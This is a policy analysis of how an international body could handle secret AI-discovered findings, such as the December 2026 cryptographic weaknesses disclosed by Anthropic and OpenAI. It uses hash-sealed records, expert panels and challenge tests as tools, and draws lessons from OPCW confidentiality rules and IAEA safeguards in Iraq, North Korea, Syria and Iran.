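Other results stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the US government began private talks over the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration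 asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials worried that China might steal it.

VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that all three did. Anthropic had put such work on hold in October, Google had almost stopped it in November, and news of OpenAI's pause came out on 30 November. The US government had therefore obtained a pause in one field of research before the public knew of any reason for it.

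On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight large technology companies backed the call.

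At least one company outside the AI industry knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and could not yet share all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to his post as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

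Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the weakened algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. Later that day, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, also without naming any weakened algorithm.

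OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the discoverers on 5 December. In a joint statement, they said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms.

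By then, investors had been acting on guesses for days. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove who owns a coin. On 3 December, four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure address formats.

### What an outsider could have checked

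An international body without ties to the US would not have known in November that there was a discovery to ask about. From 3 December it could have cited two governments that vouched for the discovery, but Britain had heard of it from the US. Whitehouse did not say whether British cryptographers had repeated the work. If they had not, his confirmation added little to the American one.

Outside experts learned more by reading the NSA's instructions closely. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack needed no quantum computer.

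*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) adds that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Schneier warned that cryptographers, unlike most people, often call something broken if any attack beats its expected level of security, even an attack that is still impractical. That would fit VandeHei's account, in which the companies had not yet cracked encryption. The deciding body could have read all these clues but not tested them.

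The companies' behaviour was somewhat better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive and would make little sense if the weaknesses were imaginary. But it could not show how urgent the problem was for everyone else. The NSA called for immediate acceleration, while the British agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

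Because the findings were secret, many people also confused them with an unrelated theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Independent cryptographers considered that attack impractical. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, feared that panic would push organisations into a rushed upgrade that could take down important systems.

### What has to stay hidden

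Secrecy does less damage when it covers only the dangerous part of a finding.

| What must stay hidden | Example | What the wider body can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| That the result exists | An attack on encryption for which no replacement is ready | Nothing yet, beyond the number of cases a panel is reviewing |
| The affected target | The December weaknesses | That AI has weakened some cryptography in use, and how urgent the danger is |
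| The method | A weakness in a named algorithm that few people know how to exploit | Which systems are at risk and what an attack would cost |
| Only the details | A model's success at attacking real software | Scores and the design of the test, without the working attacks |

The existence of a result can be valuable information, because rivals who learn of it know that a search will succeed. It is also the hardest thing to keep secret for long, since defenders need a reason to act. The vulnerable system is almost as hard to hide if the instructions for fixing it identify it, as the NSA's guidance may have done. Prince's advice to suspect both RSA and elliptic curves concealed more, but it made some people replace systems that may have been sound.

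The method behind a finding is usually the most dangerous part and the part least needed to decide whether to pause AI training. A pause might delay the next discovery and give defenders time to replace their systems, but it would not remove a weakness that has always been in the mathematics. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose argument Anthropic and OpenAI cite, objects that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

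To weigh these arguments, the body would need to know which model found the weakness, how much human experts helped and whether a publicly available model could repeat the result. A developer could disclose all of this without explaining the attack. The computing cost would also be useful, but it is more sensitive because an attacker could use it to judge whether an attempt is affordable.

### Five ways to share a finding

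Suppose a developer tells the deciding body that its unreleased model has found a fast attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Several governments want to pause training of larger models while the world replaces its encryption. Others suspect that the developer is exaggerating.

The body could appoint a small panel of cleared experts, for example seven cryptographers from seven countries. They would read the full method in a secure room and vote on fixed questions, such as whether the attack is valid and whether a state could use it within a year. If they voted seven to none on the first question and four to three on the second, the other members would know that experts with different loyalties agree the attack is valid but disagree about whether a state could use it that soon. The other members would still have to take the panel's reasoning on trust.

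Home governments could make such a panel hard to assemble. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work to hold US security clearances, and giving itself a first look at significant findings. The US normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. If it also required them for the panel, most of the seven could not serve.

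Graded disclosure gives each group only what it needs to act. The public would hear that it should update its systems, member governments would receive an estimate of the danger and a deadline, operators of affected systems would learn which curves to replace, and only the panel would see the method. Governments could then ask operators in their own countries whether the warning they received matched the one given to the body, and so catch a developer that gave inconsistent accounts. December's disclosures roughly followed this scheme, on terms the US government and the companies agreed between themselves.

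A sealed record lets people check later what a developer knew and when. It uses a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that can identify a model's weights:

1. The developer writes a report giving the method, the target, the model and the date of discovery, and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of the whole file and publishes only the hash.
3. It deposits an encrypted copy with an independent custodian, who can obtain the key if the developer refuses to open the record.
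4. When the secrecy ends, the developer or the custodian releases the file, and anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents against the hash. If the hashes match in 2029, the members can confirm that the report existed in March 2027 and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was true. A developer could also seal two contradictory reports and later open the more flattering one, so the body would have to number every record and insist on opening them all.

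Publishing a hash only after a discovery would reveal roughly when it happened. The body could avoid this by making every developer file a hash each week, even if it had found nothing. Under such a system, Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept their discovery dates secret but would still have had to account for them later.

The best way to show that an attack works is to have a trusted laboratory reproduce it, but some attacks are much easier to test than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, uses the July findings to explain the difference. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result only makes an attack faster, which is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts still have to check that the theorem means what the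 company says.

For elliptic curves, a laboratory could test the claim without seeing the method. The owner of a key picks a secret number k and publishes Q = kG, where G is a fixed point on the curve and kG means G added to itself k times under the curve's addition rule. Computing Q from k takes a fraction of a second. Recovering k from Q on a well-chosen n-bit curve takes about 2^(n/2) steps by the best general method in the open literature, or 2^128 for a 256-bit curve. The laboratory would choose k at random and send the developer only Q. If the developer returned k, the laboratory could verify it at once, and the developer could not have found it by luck.

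An attack that needs too much computation to run at full size would have to be tested on a smaller curve. Breaking a 160-bit curve by the general method takes about 2^80 steps, which would take more than 30 years on 100,000 processors each performing ten billion steps a second. A developer that returned the answer within a week would almost certainly have a better method. The other members could repeat the test with their own secret numbers. They would still have to estimate how much more computation the attack needs at 256 bits than at 160, and an attack that exploited a peculiarity of one curve might not work on a smaller one.

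Finally, the body could put a time limit on secrecy. The report might become public after a year unless two-thirds of the members voted to extend it. The members could then compare the panel's votes with the full evidence, and the panel would know this from the start.

Choosing a publication date is difficult because many organisations will take years longer than Anthropic and OpenAI to replace their encryption. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, so publishing a method for breaking the old encryption could expose old messages even after everyone had switched. The name of the affected algorithm could be published well before the method. Some findings, such as the design of a dangerous pathogen, may never be safe to publish, and for these a new panel could review the file every few years instead.

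### The chemical-weapons rules

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has handled secrets from governments and companies since 1997. Its 193 member states must declare relevant chemicals and factories and admit inspectors. Those declarations can reveal trade secrets and military information, so the Chemical Weapons Convention includes a Confidentiality Annex, and the OPCW has a detailed policy for applying it.

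The OPCW's policy classifies information at three levels, based on the harm a leak would do. OPCW Restricted is for information whose release would harm the convention or the interests of a state or company. OPCW Protected is for information whose release would cause substantial damage, and OPCW Highly Protected is for information whose release would cause serious damage. The state that supplies information can choose its level. Staff may see classified information only if their work requires it.

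Staff also sign individual secrecy agreements that last throughout their employment and for five years afterwards. If there are sufficient signs of a breach, the Director-General must open an investigation. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company whose secrets were leaked could not claim compensation from it.

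When a state and the organisation disagree over an alleged breach of confidentiality, the case can go to a confidentiality commission. Its 20 members, four from each of the organisation's five regional groups, serve as individuals. The commission tries to mediate and, if that fails, can report its findings and recommendations. It handles only breaches of confidentiality and has no power to decide whether a conclusion based on secret evidence was correct.

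A body handling AI findings could adopt the staff duties and the commission with few changes, but it would need to add a stricter classification level for material that never leaves the panel's secure room. The convention entitles all members to the data they need to be assured that the others comply, including declarations, and obliges them to protect what they receive. This works for a list of chemicals at a factory, but an attack on encryption would be useful to almost every intelligence service that received it.

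The organisation's experience also shows some of the threats. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside its headquarters. The boot of their car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network.

A year later, in May 2019, an engineering assessment leaked from inside the organisation and cast doubt on its account of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules, and the Director-General stood by the original findings. Critics thought the organisation was hiding dissent, while its defenders thought former staff were spreading partial evidence. The AI body could reduce this danger by letting panel members attach signed dissents to the sealed record and immediately publishing how many there are.

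### Who controls the secret

Secret evidence gives power to whoever holds it. A developer that leads in some field could exaggerate a danger to bring about a pause that preserves its lead. A government could show an international body the findings that support the decision it wants and classify the rest. Everyone else would have to accept the decision without being able to check it.

The US government already has some of this power. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them without explaining the secrecy. He considers the approach smart and proactive, and it may well be, but outsiders cannot tell whether those models were dangerous.

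The NSA also has mixed motives, because it spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, and points out that only people with access to classified information could answer. The US has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but he considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

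The five methods would make this kind of manipulation harder. A developer that invented an attack would fail the laboratory's test, and one that exaggerated a real attack's importance would have to persuade experts from rival countries. The body could also limit what secret evidence may justify. In Buterin's design, the signatories could withhold their weekly signatures for four weeks on the panel's word. They would then resume signing unless the developer had released evidence that all members could examine, so a mistaken or dishonest finding would interrupt computing for a month at most.

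These measures don't help when a government or company never submits a finding. The panel can judge only what it receives, and a sealed record only prevents changes to a report that somebody chose to write. If the NSA had learned of the December weaknesses first and ordered the companies to keep quiet, an international body would probably have needed an informant to find out.

Experts also lose some of their independence once they depend on access to secret findings. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know about the December findings have sworn secrecy, and any who spoke out would risk losing access to the most important event in their field. Panel members would face the same pressure. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that no single government can remove a member. But if a member's home government controlled clearances, it could still exclude a critic by refusing to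 renew theirs.

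## How does the IAEA find out what states do not declare?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has worked for decades to find what governments keep from it. Governments founded the agency in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and prevent its military use. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, its inspectors have also checked that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn their uranium or plutonium into bombs.

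IAEA inspectors mostly check declarations, the formal statements in which a state lists its nuclear material and activities. These checks are good at detecting theft from a known plant but poor at finding a secret one. For secret plants, the agency has come to rely on chemical traces, satellite images and tips from national intelligence services, though governments still disagree about the tips.

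### An ordinary year of inspections

The NPT obliges every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the checks the agency uses to confirm that a state is keeping its nuclear material in peaceful use. The state first reports all its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, this description covers the facility's layout, the flow of material through it and the features that help contain that material. A state planning a new facility should send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build.

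The operator records every delivery, shipment and loss, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA. The operator also takes stock, usually once a year. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, measure some of them and send small samples to a laboratory. They seal containers that should stay closed and install cameras where someone could remove material between visits. An intact seal and uninterrupted footage give the agency "continuity of knowledge", which means inspectors can trust an earlier measurement without repeating it.

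The central calculation is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and counts 507 kg at the end. It should have 510 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it. At a large plant, it is hard to rule out that someone took it. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore rely on seals, cameras and continuous monitoring as well as the accounts.

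The glossary describes several ways a state can try to hide that it has diverted material, meaning secretly removed it from peaceful use. The state can falsify shipping records, replace real fuel with dummies, borrow material from another facility during an inspection, or obstruct inspectors' access. When figures disagree or a seal is broken, the agency asks for an explanation and may measure again.

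Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state and reports it to the Board of Governors, the 35 governments that oversee its work. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, its conclusion covered only the material they had declared.

### How much material, and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from the smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the atoms are that readily fissile isotope.

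The agency bases the deadlines on conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Starting material | One significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | Same amounts | 1–3 weeks |
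| Either material in spent reactor fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They do not include the time needed to transport the material or assemble the weapon.

An inspection is of limited use if it detects a diversion of nuclear material only after the state has built a weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into weapon components. The agency's traditional goals were to detect a diversion within one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year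 for less enriched uranium. A monthly inspection could come up to three weeks after a state had finished converting plutonium metal.

Iraq tried to exploit the roughly six-month gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards and build a bomb before inspectors could find out. The 1991 Gulf War stopped the programme.

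### What inspectors missed in Iraq

That diversion was only a small part of what Iraq was hiding. Inspectors had been visiting its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha for years and finding the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium and design a weapon in other buildings on the same site and at sites inspectors never visited.

The agency discovered the programme only because Iraq had lost the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. That June, inspectors used US intelligence to follow a convoy of trucks and photographed calutrons, large machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September the inspectors found documents describing the weapons work and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi forces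 held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

*Personal Reflections*, a collection of essays on the agency's history, says the discovery severely damaged the agency's reputation. The inspectors had not been careless with the material they were shown, but nobody had expected them to look in the building next door. *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020) reports that the agency's director general, Hans Blix, told the Board that December that information supplied to the agency had been decisive in choosing sites to inspect. If the agency had relied only on what officials in Baghdad told it, he said, it would have become a "paper tiger".

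In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency should verify that a state's declaration is both correct (what it has declared is true) and complete (it has declared everything it should have). An Iraqi declaration could have been correct about the fuel at Tuwaitha and still omitted an entire weapons programme.

Lawyers have disputed whether the Board could do this without a new treaty. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argues that the original agreements already cover completeness, because they apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and not just the material it reports. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls this a revisionist reading that emerged after the Gulf War and was promoted on the Board by the US. The agency has the stronger position in practice, because the Board has repeated its view many times since 1992 and inspectors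 act on it. But inspectors can make little use of a right to verify completeness unless they can find undeclared sites and get into them.

### North Korea and the special inspection

The original agreements gave the agency one way to inspect places a state has not declared. It can request a special inspection if the state's information is not enough for the agency to do its job. The first serious test of this power came in North Korea.

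North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the laboratory at Yongbyon with cloths and sent the dust for analysis.

The dust showed when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After *t* years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is about 2^(t/14.35) − 1, or 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated its plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead, they indicated several separations over several years, and the plutonium did not match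 the waste that North Korea said came from the same operation.

The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or was enough for a bomb. The best evidence of the amount was in the waste from the earlier separations, and American satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold that waste. North Korea had tried to conceal one of them with earth and trees.

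Blix requested a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. At a closed Board meeting later that month, members saw the satellite images and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, but inspectors never got into the two sites.

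The evidence was unusually strong because the agency had found the contradiction through its own samples before anyone showed it the images. North Korea could not plausibly blame a foreign intelligence service for the dust in its own laboratory, but it still did not let the inspectors in.

Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013) warns against treating a special inspection as a power to compel access. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of a site suspected of hiding a violation. A special inspection, by contrast, starts with consultations between the agency and the state. The agency's Board can declare access essential and urgent, but if the state still refuses, the agency can only report the refusal. The agency later chose not to request a special inspection in Iran or Syria. A refusal would have escalated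 the dispute without necessarily producing any evidence.

### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the agency also wanted to be able to gain access without first accusing a state. Its reform plan, Programme 93+2, had two parts. The agency could carry out the first under existing agreements, by collecting environmental samples and using satellite images. The second needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol as a model text for granting it.

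A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material. It reports on uranium mines, research related to nuclear fuel, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. It also reports exports of specialised equipment, which the agency can compare with what the importing country has declared. A secret enrichment plant needs people, parts and uranium, so a state hiding one is more likely to contradict itself when it has to declare more.

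Inspectors also get "complementary access" to check these statements, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already on a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice or less. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) points out that inspections under the original agreements are hardly a surprise, since routine visits generally require at least 24 hours' notice and some require a week. The state can still protect secrets through managed access, for example by covering equipment or limiting where inspectors walk, as long as inspectors can answer the question they came with.

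The protocol does not let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and states can decline to sign it. By the end of 2024, it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. Only those 137 states can receive the "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use. The agency can draw this conclusion only if it has found no indications of diversion, of undeclared production at known facilities, or of undeclared material anywhere in the country. Because the conclusion rests on an absence of warning signs, its value depends on how thoroughly the agency has looked.

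Many countries with almost no nuclear material have signed a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections. The IAEA warns that the protocol's original version significantly limits its ability to draw a credible conclusion, because that version does not require states to submit an initial report of all their nuclear material.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applied, whereas the earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This comparison probably overstates the protocol's effectiveness, because states with nothing to hide are more willing to accept it, and a state that starts cheating can stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

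The agency has also changed how it plans inspections. It used to apply much the same criteria to similar facilities everywhere. Now it works out how each state could plausibly obtain one significant quantity, for instance by diverting spent fuel and processing it at a secret site, and concentrates on those routes. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) links this change to the lessons of Iraq and to governments' refusal to pay for more inspections as nuclear activity grew. The change also made the agency more dependent on information from others.

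### Information from intelligence services

The legal basis for receiving intelligence is one sentence in Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, under which members "should" give the agency any information they think would help it. This leaves the decision to each member, whereas the next paragraph uses "shall" for scientific results that members obtain with the agency's help.

Blix wanted the agency to make more use of this provision. In December 1991 he proposed a unit of two specialists, reporting directly to him, who would receive information from governments and advise whether to use it. He acknowledged that governments might have ulterior motives for supplying information, but thought ignoring it would be a bigger mistake. Western states supported him. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, objected that the agency would become another Interpol and that Iraq's cheating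 was no reason to distrust everyone else. In 1992 the Board compromised by confirming the agency's right to additional information without settling how it should obtain or handle intelligence. The staff were nevertheless collecting intelligence by May 1993.

The IAEA took two decades to describe its procedures to members, which it did in a 2014 document on planning safeguards state by state. The agency said there that intelligence from governments is a minor part of its information, and that staff review this intelligence critically and compare it with everything else they have.

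The IAEA's investigation of a warehouse in Iran shows how it checks claims made by other states. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material at the warehouse, in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. He complained that the agency had not acted on a secret archive that Israeli agents had stolen from Iran and that Israel had shared with the agency. Yukiya Amano, then the director general, replied that the agency took no information at face value. Its staff could look for the site in commercial satellite images, compare the claims with years of inspection records and check open sources such as scientific papers and trade data. In early 2019, inspectors took swipe samples at Turquzabad and found particles of processed uranium. The agency could then use its own laboratory results to question Iran, without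 asking anyone to trust Israel.

Swipe sampling works well for finding undeclared nuclear work because handling nuclear material leaves traces that are very hard to clean up. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single microscopic particle of uranium and tell whether it was enriched. But samples cannot show whether an engineer has calculated the yield of a warhead or designed a missile to carry one. To detect that kind of work, the agency usually needs documents or witness accounts, which are easier to fake than samples.

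Governments also restrict what the agency may do with the documents they supply. An original might identify the person who stole it, and a sharp photograph might reveal how capable a satellite is. Hibbs explains that governments degrade such evidence before handing it over, which makes it harder to authenticate. Sometimes they let the agency see documents but not keep them. In a May 2008 report on Iran, the agency acknowledged that it did not possess certain documents it had seen, so it could not give Iran copies. The accused state then has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence, and an innocent state may be unable to prove that a document is forged.

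### The forged documents about Niger

A forgery can be easy to expose once the IAEA has the documents. In 2002 the US and British governments alleged that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. The agency asked for the evidence and waited weeks for it. In February 2003 the US gave it copies of letters that supposedly described a sale of 500 tonnes of uranium from Niger.

The agency's experts established that the documents were not authentic using little more than an internet search. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before the letter's date, and another cited an obsolete constitution. The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this finding to the Security Council on 7 March. He also said that inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November, had found no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme. The US and its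 allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no such programme either.

According to Hibbs, ElBaradei's judgement on Iraq helped him and the agency win the 2005 Nobel Peace Prize. That judgement is the best evidence that the agency can reject intelligence from its most powerful member. ElBaradei could publicly describe what was wrong with the documents, and his inspectors could visit the places in question. His successors often lacked these advantages.

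### Syria's destroyed reactor

The agency can test only the intelligence it is given. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. Israel and the US believed it was a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and almost ready to run. Neither country told the agency until April 2008, when US officials briefed it and published photographs that appeared to show the inside of the building. ElBaradei criticised Israel for bombing first and the US for waiting so long.

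By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency considered this unlikely. Syria then refused further visits. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

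An inspection in the summer of 2007 could have settled the matter in a day. Israel apparently feared that Syria would use an inquiry to stall until the reactor was running, when an attack would have spread radioactive material. The fear was reasonable given how North Korea had behaved, but Israel's attack destroyed most of the evidence along with the reactor. In September 2025, 18 years after the attack, the IAEA reported that samples taken the previous year at one of three related sites also contained processed uranium.

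### Iran

In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran, including a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The agency's dispute with Iran has lasted more than 20 years, and inspectors are still trying to regain access to key sites.

The question of weapons arose in 2005, when the US shared documents with the IAEA that it said came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents described tests of high explosives and changes to a missile that would let it carry what looked like a nuclear warhead. Iran admitted that some names and details were accurate but called the documents fabrications. More than ten governments eventually supplied information, and the agency compared it with what it had learned from inspections, procurement records and interviews with foreign suppliers.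 In November 2011, the agency published the details and judged the information credible overall. The agency's final assessment in 2015 was that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and had done some further work until 2009.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors more access in return for sanctions relief. The US withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually reduced its cooperation. The archive Israel took from Iran raised new questions about undeclared sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) concluded that Turquzabad, Lavisan-Shian and Varamin had been part of an undeclared programme until the early 2000s, and that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the nuclear material there.

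On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the US later joined the attacks. The agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month.

Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in the autumn, but not to the bombed ones. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June the US and Iran signed an interim accord. According to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026), Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, insisted that the accord required access, but Iran indicated that key sites would stay closed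 until there was a final deal and the US lifted its sanctions.

Grossi said that inspectors would first check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing, but as of November they had not been able to do so. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material.

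The agency estimates that before the war in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency also estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn pure compounds of such uranium into weapon parts in one to three weeks. It has had no continuity of knowledge about this stockpile for nearly a year and a half. Much of the uranium may lie under rubble, and the strikes damaged the plants Iran would need to process it, but inspectors cannot confirm any of this without visiting the sites.

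Iran and the Western powers blame each other for the lack of access. In a joint statement in November, the US, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented access. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's acts, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In September, Iran had called routine inspections under continuous attack "materially impracticable".

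Iran has a reasonable argument for the original interruption of access. It declared a plant and was attacked the next day, which gives other governments a reason to worry about telling the agency where a facility is. The attacks are a weaker explanation for refusing access in the months without bombing. Iran's position in June was that it would give access as part of a deal to lift sanctions, although its safeguards agreement already required it to do so.

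### The dispute over independence

Iran also objects to how the questions about its undeclared sites began. In a statement carried by its state news agency (IRNA, 2024), it traced them to allegations by Israel, which has not joined the NPT and does not admit inspectors to its nuclear weapons complex. When the IAEA asked to visit two sites in 2020, Iran answered that papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services created no obligation to respond. That June, the Board voted to call on Iran to grant access, with Russia and China opposed and seven members abstaining, including India, Pakistan and South Africa. Iran admitted the inspectors later that summer, and they found uranium particles at both sites.

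Russia's criticism is more general. Its diplomats have called the agency's approach "intelligence-driven", a play on the agency's phrase "information-driven safeguards". Maslov and Ustinov, who were serving at Russia's mission in Vienna when they wrote, want the agency to use a government's information in its conclusions only if it is ready to defend that information in an open discussion with members. The US has accused Russia of trying to stop the agency from evaluating all the information it has, and Western governments regard the Russian proposal as micromanagement.

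Past cases give good reason to worry about misuse. In the 1990s the US used the UN commission that was disarming Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi leadership. In 2012 someone gave the Associated Press (AP) a graph of warhead calculations, attributed to Iran, that the IAEA had probably already been evaluating. The AP described its sources as officials of a country critical of Iran's programme who wanted to strengthen their case. Hibbs warned that careless handling of such material could seriously damage the IAEA's credibility.

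Maslov and Ustinov overstate the role of information from third parties when they argue that it was the basis for almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance. The agency's own samples exposed the contradiction in North Korea. Romania's new government itself reported its predecessor's secret experiments in 1992, and Libya admitted its weapons programme in 2003, though only after secret talks with the US and Britain. The argument fits Syria and the findings about weapons design in Iran much better.

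Under the Russian rule, the agency might have to abandon a good lead because the government that supplied it would not let it be published. Governments would probably also share less. A narrower rule that kept most of the benefit would let the agency use secret information to decide where to look, but require it to base any accusation only on evidence it can show the accused. The finding on Turquzabad would meet that requirement because it rests on samples, but much of the 2011 report on Iran would not, because samples cannot confirm work done on paper.

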